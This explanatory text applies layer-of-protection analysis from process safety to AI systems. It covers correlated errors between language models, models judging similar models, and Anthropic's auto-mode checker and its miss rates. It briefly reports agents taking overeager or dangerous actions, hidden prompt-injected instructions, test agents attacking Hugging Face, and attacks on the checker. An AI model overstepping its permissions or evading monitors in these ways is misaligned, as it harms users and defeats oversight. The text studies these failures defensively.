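Voting removes any mistake that only one member of the group makes, whether or not the other mistakes are independent. One explanation inferred from the published counts is that 18 of the 48 programs share a mistake that affects the same 419 inputs, and nearly all other failures occur in one program at a time. The shared mistake would then account for 157 of the average program's 387 failures. A random group of three would contain at least two of the 18 programs 31% of the time, and so lose the vote on those 419 inputs. That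 gives an average of about 131 failures per group, which matches the result.

On this reading, voting removed almost all of the 230 failures that were peculiar to one program but reduced the 157 shared ones only to 131. The worst program accounts for 218 of the average 387 failures, so much of the benefit was protection against choosing that program. This protection is still valuable, because a company usually cannot tell which program is the bad one. Ron and colleagues could tell only because they had a reference program to compare with, and a company that had a correct reference program could use it instead of voting.

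The improvement also varies across sets of tasks. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, summarizes another 2026 experiment, in which Nogueira and colleagues tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Letting five programs vote gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

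### Models that agree when they are wrong

A company that uses one language model to check another also needs to know whether the two make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

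Random choice is a weak baseline, since a question may have one wrong answer that is especially plausible. But if one model checks another and both pick that answer, the error gets through regardless of why they agree.

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also did so, even when they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, a typical increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 percentage points more agreement, while coming from the same company was associated with only 2. Buying a checker from another supplier may therefore add less independence than it seems.

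Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This method overrated models less accurate than the marker, because it marked shared errors as correct, and underrated more accurate ones. In another test, 20 models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In a simulated market, each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% (0.75^20) if the firms had chosen applicants independently.

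Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right, or both be wrong, on 82% of questions by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The basic form of their measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

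If the two models match on 91% of the questions, they score (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues refined this score by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability each model gives to every answer.

They then had 9 models judge free-form answers by 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. The higher marks were partly deserved, because good models resemble good judges, but a weaker correlation remained after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a judge rated a small model of its own family as 71% correct and a larger model from another company as 67% correct, although the larger model scored 51% on the multiple-choice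 version and the smaller one 41%.

Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of popular models become more alike as the models improve, and Kim and colleagues found the same. Both teams tested models from around 2024, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, mostly on multiple-choice questions, so applying the trend to 2026 models is an extrapolation. The coding experiment used 2026 models, but it doesn't settle whether the trend continues, because more than half of its programs had no errors and the faulty ones were very similar.

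### A correlation that proves less than it seems to

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models were GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all old by 2026. For each forecast, Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from the probability. These errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as usual for people. Spiro concluded that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

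The measure exaggerates the similarity, because both models' errors contain the same outcome. Consider two forecasters who know nothing and name probabilities at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half the events happen, the outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each set of guesses a variance of 0.04. The correlation between the two sets of errors is then

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

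although the forecasters have nothing in common. Spiro's 0.74 to 0.82 therefore does not show by itself that the models share mistakes, and a comparison with people would be fair only if the people's figure came from the same calculation on similar questions.

A simpler result from the same study is better evidence. All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. Averaging the three forecasts would leave an overestimate of about 11 points, because errors in the same direction do not cancel.

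### A ratio for a builder and its checker

Ghanem proposes measuring independence directly for any pair in which one party produces work and the other checks it. The producer might be a model that writes code, and the checker another model, a fixed program or a person. The coincident-failure ratio is

ratio = checker's miss rate on the builder's own errors / checker's miss rate on errors planted independently

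A ratio of 1 means the builder's errors are no harder for the checker to find than anyone else's, so multiplying is valid. If the ratio is above 1, the checker is more likely to miss the builder's errors.

Suppose that the model in the invoice program misreads one amount in a hundred, and that a second model checks every reading. Staff plant wrong amounts in a set of test invoices, and the checker misses 5% of them. Multiplication gives 0.01 × 0.05, or one undetected error in 2,000 invoices. Staff then look at misreadings that the first model made by itself, and find that the checker misses 30% of those. The ratio is 6, and the true rate of undetected errors is 3 in 1,000. Over 15,000 invoices a year, the company would pay 45 wrong amounts instead of 7 or 8. (The figures are invented.)

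To measure the ratio, staff would have to check about 4,000 invoices by hand to collect 40 of the model's own errors. If the checker missed 12 of the 40, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 44%, and the ratio anywhere from 3 to 9. Better models make fewer errors, so collecting enough of them takes even longer. Ghanem recommends measuring a separate ratio for each type of error, and measuring again whenever either model changes.

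A high ratio also has more than one possible cause. The two models may have learned the same habits from the same text, or the builder's errors may occur on blurred invoices that anybody would misread. Staff could find out which by giving the same invoices to a person who has seen neither model's answer. If the person also misses far more of the builder's errors than of the planted ones, the invoices are difficult, and replacing the checking model would not help much.

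Ghanem's article contains no experiment. He hypothesizes that models which write, defend and test software fail together, and notes that researchers have measured this only in part, for example in pairs of generated programs and in models that judge other models.

### What lowers the ratio

The easiest change is to use a different model as the checker. Ghanem would require this by default, but he considers a different supplier weak evidence of independence, because suppliers train on much of the same public text and sometimes start from the same base model. He cites a comparison of nine models that all made broadly the same coding errors. An attacker's text that deceives one model may also deceive another.

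People and models learn differently, so a human reviewer should share fewer of a model's errors than a second model would. But a reviewer who sees the model's answer first may accept it without checking. Ghanem therefore suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's, and that managers occasionally plant errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention.

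Fixed rules can lower the ratio much further because they do not depend on training text. For example, the invoice program compares each amount with the company's order. A blurred scan or a hidden instruction in the email may mislead two models at once, but it does not change the order. However, a rule covers only what its author thought of. If the amount is correct but the goods never arrived, the comparison finds nothing wrong. A rule and a model can also fail from the same cause. If somebody has altered the order in the company's database, the rule and a model that reads the same record will both accept the false amount. Three alarms at Buncefield had a similar weakness because they relied on one gauge.

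A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, not just the tested ones. Programmers have written such a proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). A computer checks each step, so it does not matter whether a person or a model wrote the proof. The result still depends on assumptions about the hardware and other software. Proofs are also practical only for properties that somebody can state exactly, so they could cover "never pay more than the weekly limit" but not "never pay a fraudster."

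Neither rules nor proofs can detect a mistake in the specification, because they use it as the standard. If someone typed a weekly limit of £500,000 into the specification instead of £50,000, the proof would still be valid, and the program could pay out ten times the intended limit. Ghanem would therefore leave decisions about the specification to the people the system serves.

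## Physical and programmable safeguards in a plant

A layer analysis can assign the same probability of failure on demand (PFD), 0.01, to a spring-loaded relief valve and to an automatic shutdown built to SIL 2. An analyst could then swap one for the other without changing the calculated risk. But the valve is a mechanical device and the shutdown depends partly on a program, so they fail for different reasons.

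In a relief valve, a spring holds a disc shut over an opening in the vessel. The vapour pushes against the disc with a force of

F = P × A

where P is the pressure and A is the area of the opening. If the opening is 5 cm across and the pressure is 10 bar, the force is about 2,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 200 kg. A crew that wants the valve to open at 10 bar tightens the spring until it can hold exactly that much. The valve needs no electricity and receives no signals, and changing its setting takes a person with a tool.

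A programmed shutdown does a similar job with a chain of devices. A transmitter turns the pressure into an electrical signal, and a small computer called a logic solver compares the signal with a limit. If the signal exceeds the limit, the computer cuts the current that holds the steam valve open, and the valve closes. The shutdown can act earlier than the relief valve and can combine several readings. It also stops the heat instead of letting vapour out, which is an advantage if the vapour is poisonous.

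### Failures that have a rate

Engineers call it a random failure when corrosion, dirt or wear makes a relief valve stick. A company with several hundred valves can count how many it finds stuck each year and use that rate in the PFD formula. The same goes for the transmitter and the steam valve in a programmed shutdown.

A program does not wear out. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that its faults are there from the start and stay until somebody removes them. Suppose a program stores pressure in thousandths of a bar, in a common number format whose largest value is 32,767. It handles 32 bar correctly. At 33 bar the number is too large for the format, and in many systems it wraps round to about −32,500. That is below the program's pressure limit, so the program leaves the steam on. It does this at 33 bar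 every time, in every plant that runs a copy, and a yearly test at 20 bar would never find the fault.

The first Ariane 5 rocket was destroyed in 1996, about 40 seconds after launch, because a number was too large for the format its software used to store it. Its backup computer ran the same program and had already failed in the same way.

Mechanical devices can have systematic failures too, such as a relief valve that is too small for the flow. Software can appear to fail at random because the plant supplies its inputs at unpredictable times. If one real emergency in a thousand takes the pressure past 33 bar, the faulty program has a PFD of 0.001 from this cause. The PFD depends on the emergencies as well as the program, so the same program could have a PFD of 0.5 at a plant with higher pressures. Calculating either figure requires knowing about the fault.

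### How the standards treat software

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industry. For hardware, both require a calculated PFD within the SIL band. For software, they prescribe practices such as written specifications, reviews and tests, with stricter requirements at higher SILs.

IEC 61508 gives statistics one role in assessing software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends testing with realistic random inputs at SIL 4, but that another part accepts that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. A SIL 2 label on a shutdown function therefore combines a measured figure for the hardware with a judgement that careful work has made the program good enough.

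It is still unclear how good a program the prescribed methods produce. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following its methods proves. They also complained that nobody collects the evidence that could settle the question, such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

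The layer analysis gives the ordinary control system very little credit. This system is usually a large program that engineers adjust often. According to *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004), IEC 61511 defines it as a system that performs no function with a claimed SIL, so the analysis assigns a control loop a PFD of 0.1.

Few safety functions need a high SIL. On an offshore gas platform that Foord and colleagues call reasonably typical, 281 of 300 functions needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2. If an analysis results in a requirement for SIL 3 or 4, they advise checking whether the plant relies too heavily on its shutdown system and needs a redesign.

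### How much testing can show

Some systems must be far more reliable than a plant's shutdown system. Butler and Finelli considered flight-control software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program would run for 10 billion hours on average, or 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years for one failure.

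Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what testers may conclude if they see no failures at all. For someone who starts with no other knowledge of the program, they derived

chance of no failure in the next t hours = T / (T + t)

where T is the number of hours the program has already run without failing. After 1,000 perfect hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To be 99% sure that it will last a year, the testers need 99 years of perfect running.

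Other evidence, such as a good record with similar programs, can strengthen the case. But Littlewood and Strigini show that a person who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a million hours must practically have believed the million-hour figure before testing.

Correcting faults during testing does not close the gap, because the frequent faults turn up early and the rare ones remain. By the 40th failure of one command system, testing had taken about 22 times as long as the estimated average time between failures, and by the 130th the ratio was 70. Littlewood and Strigini also cite a study of large systems in which a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Corrections can also introduce new faults.

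A plant shutdown is easier to test because it acts only on demand, and testers can simulate one emergency after another. A shutdown with a PFD of p passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. With a PFD of 0.01, it would pass 300 tests in a row only about one time in twenty, so 300 successes are fairly strong evidence that the PFD is below 0.01. The table gives the number of tests for each level and the time they would take at ten minutes each.

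| PFD to demonstrate | Tests without a failure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (SIL 1) | 30 | 5 hours |
| 0.01 (SIL 2) | 300 | 2 days |
| 0.001 (SIL 3) | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 0.0001 (SIL 4) | 30,000 | 7 months |
| 0.000000001 | 3 billion | 57,000 years |

According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article, the protection system of a reactor then proposed for Britain had to meet the figure in the last row, which was a hundred times stricter than the figure for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

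The argument that testing cannot establish software reliability is therefore strongest for aircraft and reactors, and much weaker for the single SIL 2 function on the gas platform. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can cover a system quickly if it receives few inputs and each test is short.

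However, the tests must resemble real emergencies. Three hundred tests that all stop at 20 bar don't show what happens at 33 bar. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computers had made long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubts were now whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted.

### Why a spring is easier to check

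The computer scientist David Parnas resigned in 1985 from a panel advising the American "Star Wars" missile defence programme. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, the set of essays he submitted with his resignation, explained why he thought nobody could make the programme's software trustworthy. One reason was that software lacks continuity. An analogue device follows a continuous function, so its behaviour at two settings is a guide to its behaviour between them (Wordyard, 2007, summarizing Parnas). A relief valve that stays shut at 9 bar and opens fully at 11 will open somewhere in between, but the program with the faulty number format works correctly at 32 bar and fails completely at 33.

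Continuity also lets engineers add a safety margin. A vessel that survives 15 bar in a test will almost certainly survive 10, because pressure is the stress that breaks it. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually has no such measure of stress. It fails on particular combinations of events, so a program that handles a heavy load of data may still fail on one ordinary message.

Nancy Leveson, who with John Knight ran the 1986 experiment on separately written programs, adds that designers have to keep machines simple because of the limits of physical materials. Every extra lever in a mechanical trip costs money, takes up space and can jam. Conditions in a program are so cheap and easy to add that designers keep adding them until nobody understands how they all interact, a problem she calls "the curse of flexibility".

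A program can also do exactly what its specification requires and still cause an accident. Kletz described a reactor whose computer was programmed to sound an alarm and leave every setting unchanged if anything went wrong. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added the catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. The computer kept the cooling water at too low a flow while the operators looked into the oil. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents through the relief valve. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes Leveson's more general point that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

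Building a safeguard from electronics instead of software would not necessarily make it easier to check. Littlewood and Strigini compare a thermostat that uses a strip of two metals, which bends as it warms, with one that runs a program. The strip is easier to trust because it is simpler. They argue that if the job itself is complicated, a purely electronic version may be as hard to check as a program.

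### Triton, 2017

In August 2017 the safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down part of the plant for no obvious reason. The system used Triconex controllers made by Schneider Electric. Investigators found that intruders had reached the workstation engineers used to program the controllers and had tried to reprogram them. A mismatch between the controllers' duplicate processors triggered the shutdown. The security company FireEye described the attack that December and named the intruders' software Triton. FireEye thought the intruders were preparing to cause physical damage and had triggered the shutdown by accident.

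Nobody was hurt. In 2022 American prosecutors published an indictment accusing an employee of a Russian state research institute of taking part.

FireEye reported that the intruders also had access to the control system. An intruder who controls both that system and the shutdown system can push a process past its limits and at the same time switch off the shutdown meant to prevent an accident. Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities would therefore be wrong here, even though each had its own equipment.

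The two systems were separate machines on connected networks. The controllers had a physical safeguard, a key switch that prevents program changes when set to "run". Staff at the Saudi plant had left it set to "program", much as the contractor at Buncefield had left off the padlock. A network link that only let data out would also have blocked changes from elsewhere on the network.

### Asking what an intruder could disable

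In a 2019 book, Edward Marszal and Jim McGlone of Kenexis describe a remedy called the security process-hazard review. It starts from the list of possible accidents that a hazard team has already drawn up. For each accident, the reviewers ask whether someone could use a computer both to trigger the cause and to disable every safeguard. If the cause or any safeguard can't be reached through a computer, they move on to the next accident. Otherwise the plant adds a safeguard that no computer can disable or, if that isn't possible, strengthens the computers' security.

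In the distillation column example from the layer analysis, the review can distinguish two designs that otherwise look equal. One has a relief valve and a SIL 1 shutdown. The other has a SIL 3 shutdown and no relief valve, which saves the cost of handling the released vapour.

| | With a relief valve | Without a relief valve | Could an intruder cause or disable it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling control fails | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year | Yes |
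| Operator misses the alarm | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes, if the alarm appears on a screen |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | No valve | No |
| Automatic shutdown fails | 0.1 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Column bursts by ordinary failure | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year | |
| Column bursts if an intruder controls every computer | 1 attack in 100 | Every attack | |

The two designs meet the same target for ordinary failures, but an intruder can burst the second column whenever they choose. The reviewers would therefore ask for the relief valve to be restored. They can decide this without estimating how often attacks happen, which nobody can do reliably.

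The relief valve must also be large enough to release the vapour an intruder could produce. Designers usually size a valve for one cause at a time, such as lost cooling. In an invented example, lost cooling produces 10 tonnes of vapour an hour, and the valve can release 12. An intruder who stopped the cooling and also opened the steam valve fully could produce 16. Designers could fit a larger relief valve, or put a plate with a small hole in the steam pipe, which limits the flow however far the steam valve opens.

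If an intruder disables a steam turbine's speed control, the turbine can spin until it flies apart. Many older turbines protect against this with a bolt held in the shaft by a spring. The force pushing the bolt outwards grows with the square of the speed, so at 110% of normal speed it is 21% greater. This overcomes the spring, and the bolt moves out and strikes a lever that shuts off the steam.

Mechanical devices react only to simple physical quantities, so none would detect that an intruder had changed a recipe to add the wrong ingredient. An intruder could also make a relief valve open repeatedly, which wastes material and may release something toxic.

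Designers can also make the programmable parts less dangerous. According to Summers's *Inherently Safer Automation*, the second edition of CCPS's guidelines on safe automation applies the principles of inherently safer design to control and shutdown systems. One aim is to make dangerous failures less likely when a supporting service breaks down. For example, a steam valve that needs current to stay open will close in a power cut.

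### Artificial intelligence in plants

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone, and that it can invent plausible but false information. It concludes that "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. (LLMs are large language models.)

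The guidance is voluntary, and "almost certainly" allows for exceptions. It is more lenient toward small predictive models. It says some modern controllers already run them to detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state, which is close to a safety job. It says language models are typically used in the business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

CISA also advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to make sure that every process can return to conventional automation or manual operation. It prefers that plants push data out to the AI, so that the AI has no standing connection into the plant. It warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand, which would make manual operation a weaker fallback.

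Plants following the guidance compare an AI system's false alarms with the number of real faults. In an invented example, a model checks a pump every minute, gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks and always detects the pump's one real fault a year. It would raise about 53 false alarms for each true one, and operators might well stop responding.

Some plants already let a learned program control equipment directly. In early 2022 Yokogawa, which makes control systems, and the chemical company JSR let such a program run part of a distillation column for 35 days. It had learned by trial and error on a simulator, and it set valves that experienced operators had previously adjusted by hand. The plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, adopted the program permanently in 2023. The program took over a normal operating task, and the plant's conventional safety equipment stayed in place.

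Google has described in more detail the checks around a learned controller for the cooling plants in its data centers. Every five minutes, the AI chooses settings that should save energy. Before applying them, the local control system checks each setting against the operators' limits. Staff can return to ordinary automation at any time.

### Standards for AI in safety systems

IEC 61508 is poorly suited to machine learning. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, note that the standard does not recommend AI for correcting faults, and that its methods assume engineers can trace each requirement to a particular part of the program. No particular part of a neural network corresponds to a requirement, so engineers have to validate the whole system again after any retraining.

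Their simplest remedy is an independent monitor that watches the learned component and stops it, or substitutes a safe value, when the output is dangerous. The monitor must then meet the SIL that the learned component would otherwise have needed, and the component no longer needs one.

In 2024 ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety that gives guidance but sets no requirements. It classifies an AI system by how it affects safety, from A1, where it makes automated decisions inside a safety system, to D, where it has no effect on the safety function. It also sorts AI technologies by whether existing methods for developing and checking them work fully, partly or not at all. A fuller document, TS 22440, was still a committee draft when *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin,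 2026) described it.

Flehmig and colleagues designed a level D system for ships that refuel with hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, two models estimate the size of the leak and forecast how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. Whatever the models predict, a separate conventional shutdown closes the valves when the concentration reaches about 4%, the lowest at which hydrogen can burn. The system was tested on recorded releases in an open-ended channel, not on a ship, and the average error of the concentration forecast was nearly twice the precision of the sensors.

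A wrong forecast cannot stop the shutdown from working, but in this design the models and the shutdown use the same hydrogen sensors. If a sensor sticks at a low reading, the forecast may show no danger and the shutdown may not trip, so an analyst could not count the operator's response to the forecast as an independent layer.

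## Layer analysis for an automated AI component

Layer-of-protection analysis needs one cause and one consequence, so an analyst must first choose an accident for the invoice program. Suppose the accident is a payment the company did not owe and cannot get back. Fixed code already compares each amount with the company's orders, so the errors that matter are those it misses, such as paying for goods that never arrived.

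In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a checker for the company's coding agent, engineers give four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. All four could apply to invoices. The program may be overeager, and pay a disputed bill because the supplier complains that it is late. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a credit note as a bill. Somebody may have hidden an instruction in an attachment. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic had not seen in practice. The analyst adds up these causes, as for the distillation column. Suppose they come to 10 serious errors a year among some 15,000 invoices. (All the figures for the invoice program are invented.)

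The company has two safeguards. A second model checks every payment, and in a test with planted errors it missed 10%. An employee then looks at each payment and misses 10% of the bad ones that get that far. Multiplying gives

10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1

or one bad payment in ten years. But the two models may make similar mistakes. If the second model misses the first one's own errors five times as often as planted ones (a coincident-failure ratio of 5), the result is 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, or one bad payment every two years.

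The employee's 10% is doubtful too, because any bad payment that reaches the employee has already got past two models and may be harder to spot than the average error. The table shows how the result changes. Its last row uses a miss rate that Anthropic measured in people approving an agent's commands.

| Second model misses | Employee misses | Bad payments a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1 |
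| 50% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 30% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 86% | 4.3 |

None of these rates affects how much money the program can reach. If it pays from the £50,000 weekly account, one bad payment every two years costs at most £25,000 a year on average. If it has a login to the full £2 million, the average could be as high as £1 million a year.

However, the weekly top-up weakens the cap, because the company could lose £300,000 if nobody notices the bad payments for six weeks. Staff could wait to refill the account until somebody has compared the previous week's payments with the goods received. The loss would then stay at £50,000, but only if that person does the comparison properly.

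### Stuck valves and fallible checkers

Testing a relief valve twice as often halves its probability of failure on demand (PFD), because a stuck valve stays stuck until a crew tests it. The second model mostly fails differently, getting some invoices right and others wrong on the same day. Testing it twice as often gives the company a better estimate of the miss rate but does not lower it.

Frequent demands also affect the two differently. A valve cannot let through more accidents than it has breakdowns, however often the pressure rises. The second model has no such limit, because it could miss the error in any bad invoice. If the program made 100 errors a year instead of 10, ten times as many would get past the second model.

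A checker can also get stuck. A software update might stop it from receiving attachments, or someone might set it to approve everything when its supplier's service is down. Suppose this happens once a year and goes unnoticed for two weeks, or about 4% of the year. That hardly matters for a checker that misses half of the errors, but it would raise the average miss rate of a very good one from 1% to nearly 5%. Frequent tests do help here, because staff who plant one obvious error every morning will find a stuck checker within a day. The payment system can also hold every payment until the checker answers, much as a steam valve that needs current to stay open closes in a power cut.

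### What the safeguards share

To judge whether the layers are independent, the analyst can look for four things that the program and its safeguards might have in common.

| Shared item | How it could defeat both | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Both misread the same kind of invoice | Miss rate on the program's own errors |
| Supplier | One update changes both overnight | Whether the company chooses when each one updates |
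| Data | Both trust the same altered supplier record | Whether any safeguard looks at another source |
| Login | The program can edit the checker's settings or approve its own payment | Every credential that can change each safeguard |

A shared login is the most serious of these, because a single wrong action could remove a layer completely. It is also the easiest to find, since the company can list its credentials in an afternoon.

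The checker in Anthropic's coding agent and the agent itself are both Claude models, so they share a supplier. Anthropic separated them by what they read. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Adding that material made the checker worse at catching overeager actions in Anthropic's tests.

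The checker missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out, and 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, a rate about three times as high. The two sets contain different kinds of action, so this is not a true coincident-failure ratio, but it does suggest that a company should distrust a miss rate measured only on planted errors. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

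Some of those misses result from reducing false alarms for convenience. A quick filter that leans towards blocking missed 6.6% of the real cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower stage, which reconsiders whatever the filter blocks, cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. At those rates, the filter alone would wrongly hold about 1,275 of the company's 15,000 invoices a year, and the full checker about 60. Few companies would choose the filter alone, although it is the better layer because it misses fewer real cases.

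### Three thousand trials

A layer must also be auditable. To claim with 95% confidence that the second model misses fewer than 1 error in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 trials without a miss, because 0.999^3000 is about 5%. The same number applies to a SIL 3 shutdown. If the model misses one error, the company needs about 4,700 trials.

The program makes only 10 serious errors a year, so collecting 3,000 real ones would take 300 years. Planting 3,000 false invoices might take a few days, but they are probably easier to catch than real errors, so the test may understate the miss rate. A small sample of real errors leaves the miss rate uncertain. With about nine misses in Anthropic's 52 real cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

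Trials can also differ from real use in unexpected ways. When OpenAI let a limited number of its own staff use a model built for long tasks, they saw failures that its pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to build new tests, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

The result also applies only to the version the company tested. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, attacked Anthropic's checker, and Anthropic then strengthened it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, on new attacks, the stronger version caught about half of those the old one had missed but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Because even an improvement can introduce new misses, a company has to repeat the 3,000 trials for each new version. It can delay this by staying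 on one version, but only until the supplier retires it.

### People who approve agents' requests

Many companies rely on an employee as the last layer of protection. The best figures on how people behave in this role come from coding agents, because these agents often ask for permission. Users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission requests when Anthropic first described the checker, and 97% by August 2026.

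A high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, perfect reviewers would approve 99.9%. Other figures are more worrying. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, so they do push back when they see a whole plan. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had stopped the requests by bypassing permissions or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer.

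Anthropic then tested the reviewers directly. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in an artificial environment and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

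The published counts also show that a person would add little as a second layer. Testers had refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker let through, or about 5%, compared with 14% of all the commands. Using both would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%. Even if people's mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, the share would have fallen only to 9.5%, because people caught so few dangerous commands overall.

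The results favour the product that Anthropic was promoting, and testers who know that nothing real is at stake may care less than an accountant who has to explain a missing £40,000. Those concerns don't explain the drop after 50 requests as easily. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people chose their own mode and may have used each one for different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes.

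Dobbe summarizes a lesson from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson that an operator's mistakes come from the surroundings in which the operator works. This suggests that paying the employee to be more careful would miss the cause. In the invoice example, five errors a year get past the second model, so an employee who looks at 300 payments a week would see a bad one about every ten weeks. Almost anyone would start approving payments without checking them carefully. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes the wider pattern, "automation bias", as a tendency to trust a system's results without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts them.

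If the employee saw only the payments that the second model flags, they would no longer be a layer of protection against that model's misses, though their job would be more interesting. Selecting payments by a rule that doesn't depend on the second model's output avoids this. For example, the employee could check every payment above £5,000 and a random tenth of the rest, but they would not catch problems in the other nine tenths.

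### Layered defence as AI developers describe it

Leading AI developers now describe their safeguards in similar terms. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted in a November update that developers were combining safeguards during training, at release and afterwards, to limit the damage when one fails. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), calls this approach, known as defence in depth, a core principle of risk management. A typical system combines a model trained to refuse harmful requests with filters on its inputs and outputs.

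The 2026 report also notes that attackers who try to get around the safeguards still succeed at a high rate, and that some safeguards have much less evidence behind them than others. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* mentions that the report illustrates layered safeguards with slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the holes are in different places.

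In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It did so after agents in one of its tests attacked Hugging Face. Ideally, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the documents would amount to safety cases, which are assurance cases like those Adler and Klaes propose. Safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes they will be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

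OpenAI's safety cases would cover alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as people intend; containment, which restricts what it can reach; and monitoring, which looks for bad behaviour while there is still time to stop it. A layer analyst would count alignment training as lowering the frequency of the initiating event, monitoring as a protection layer, and containment as limiting the size of the accident. That makes the combination stronger than three monitors would be, since each part can help even if another does little.

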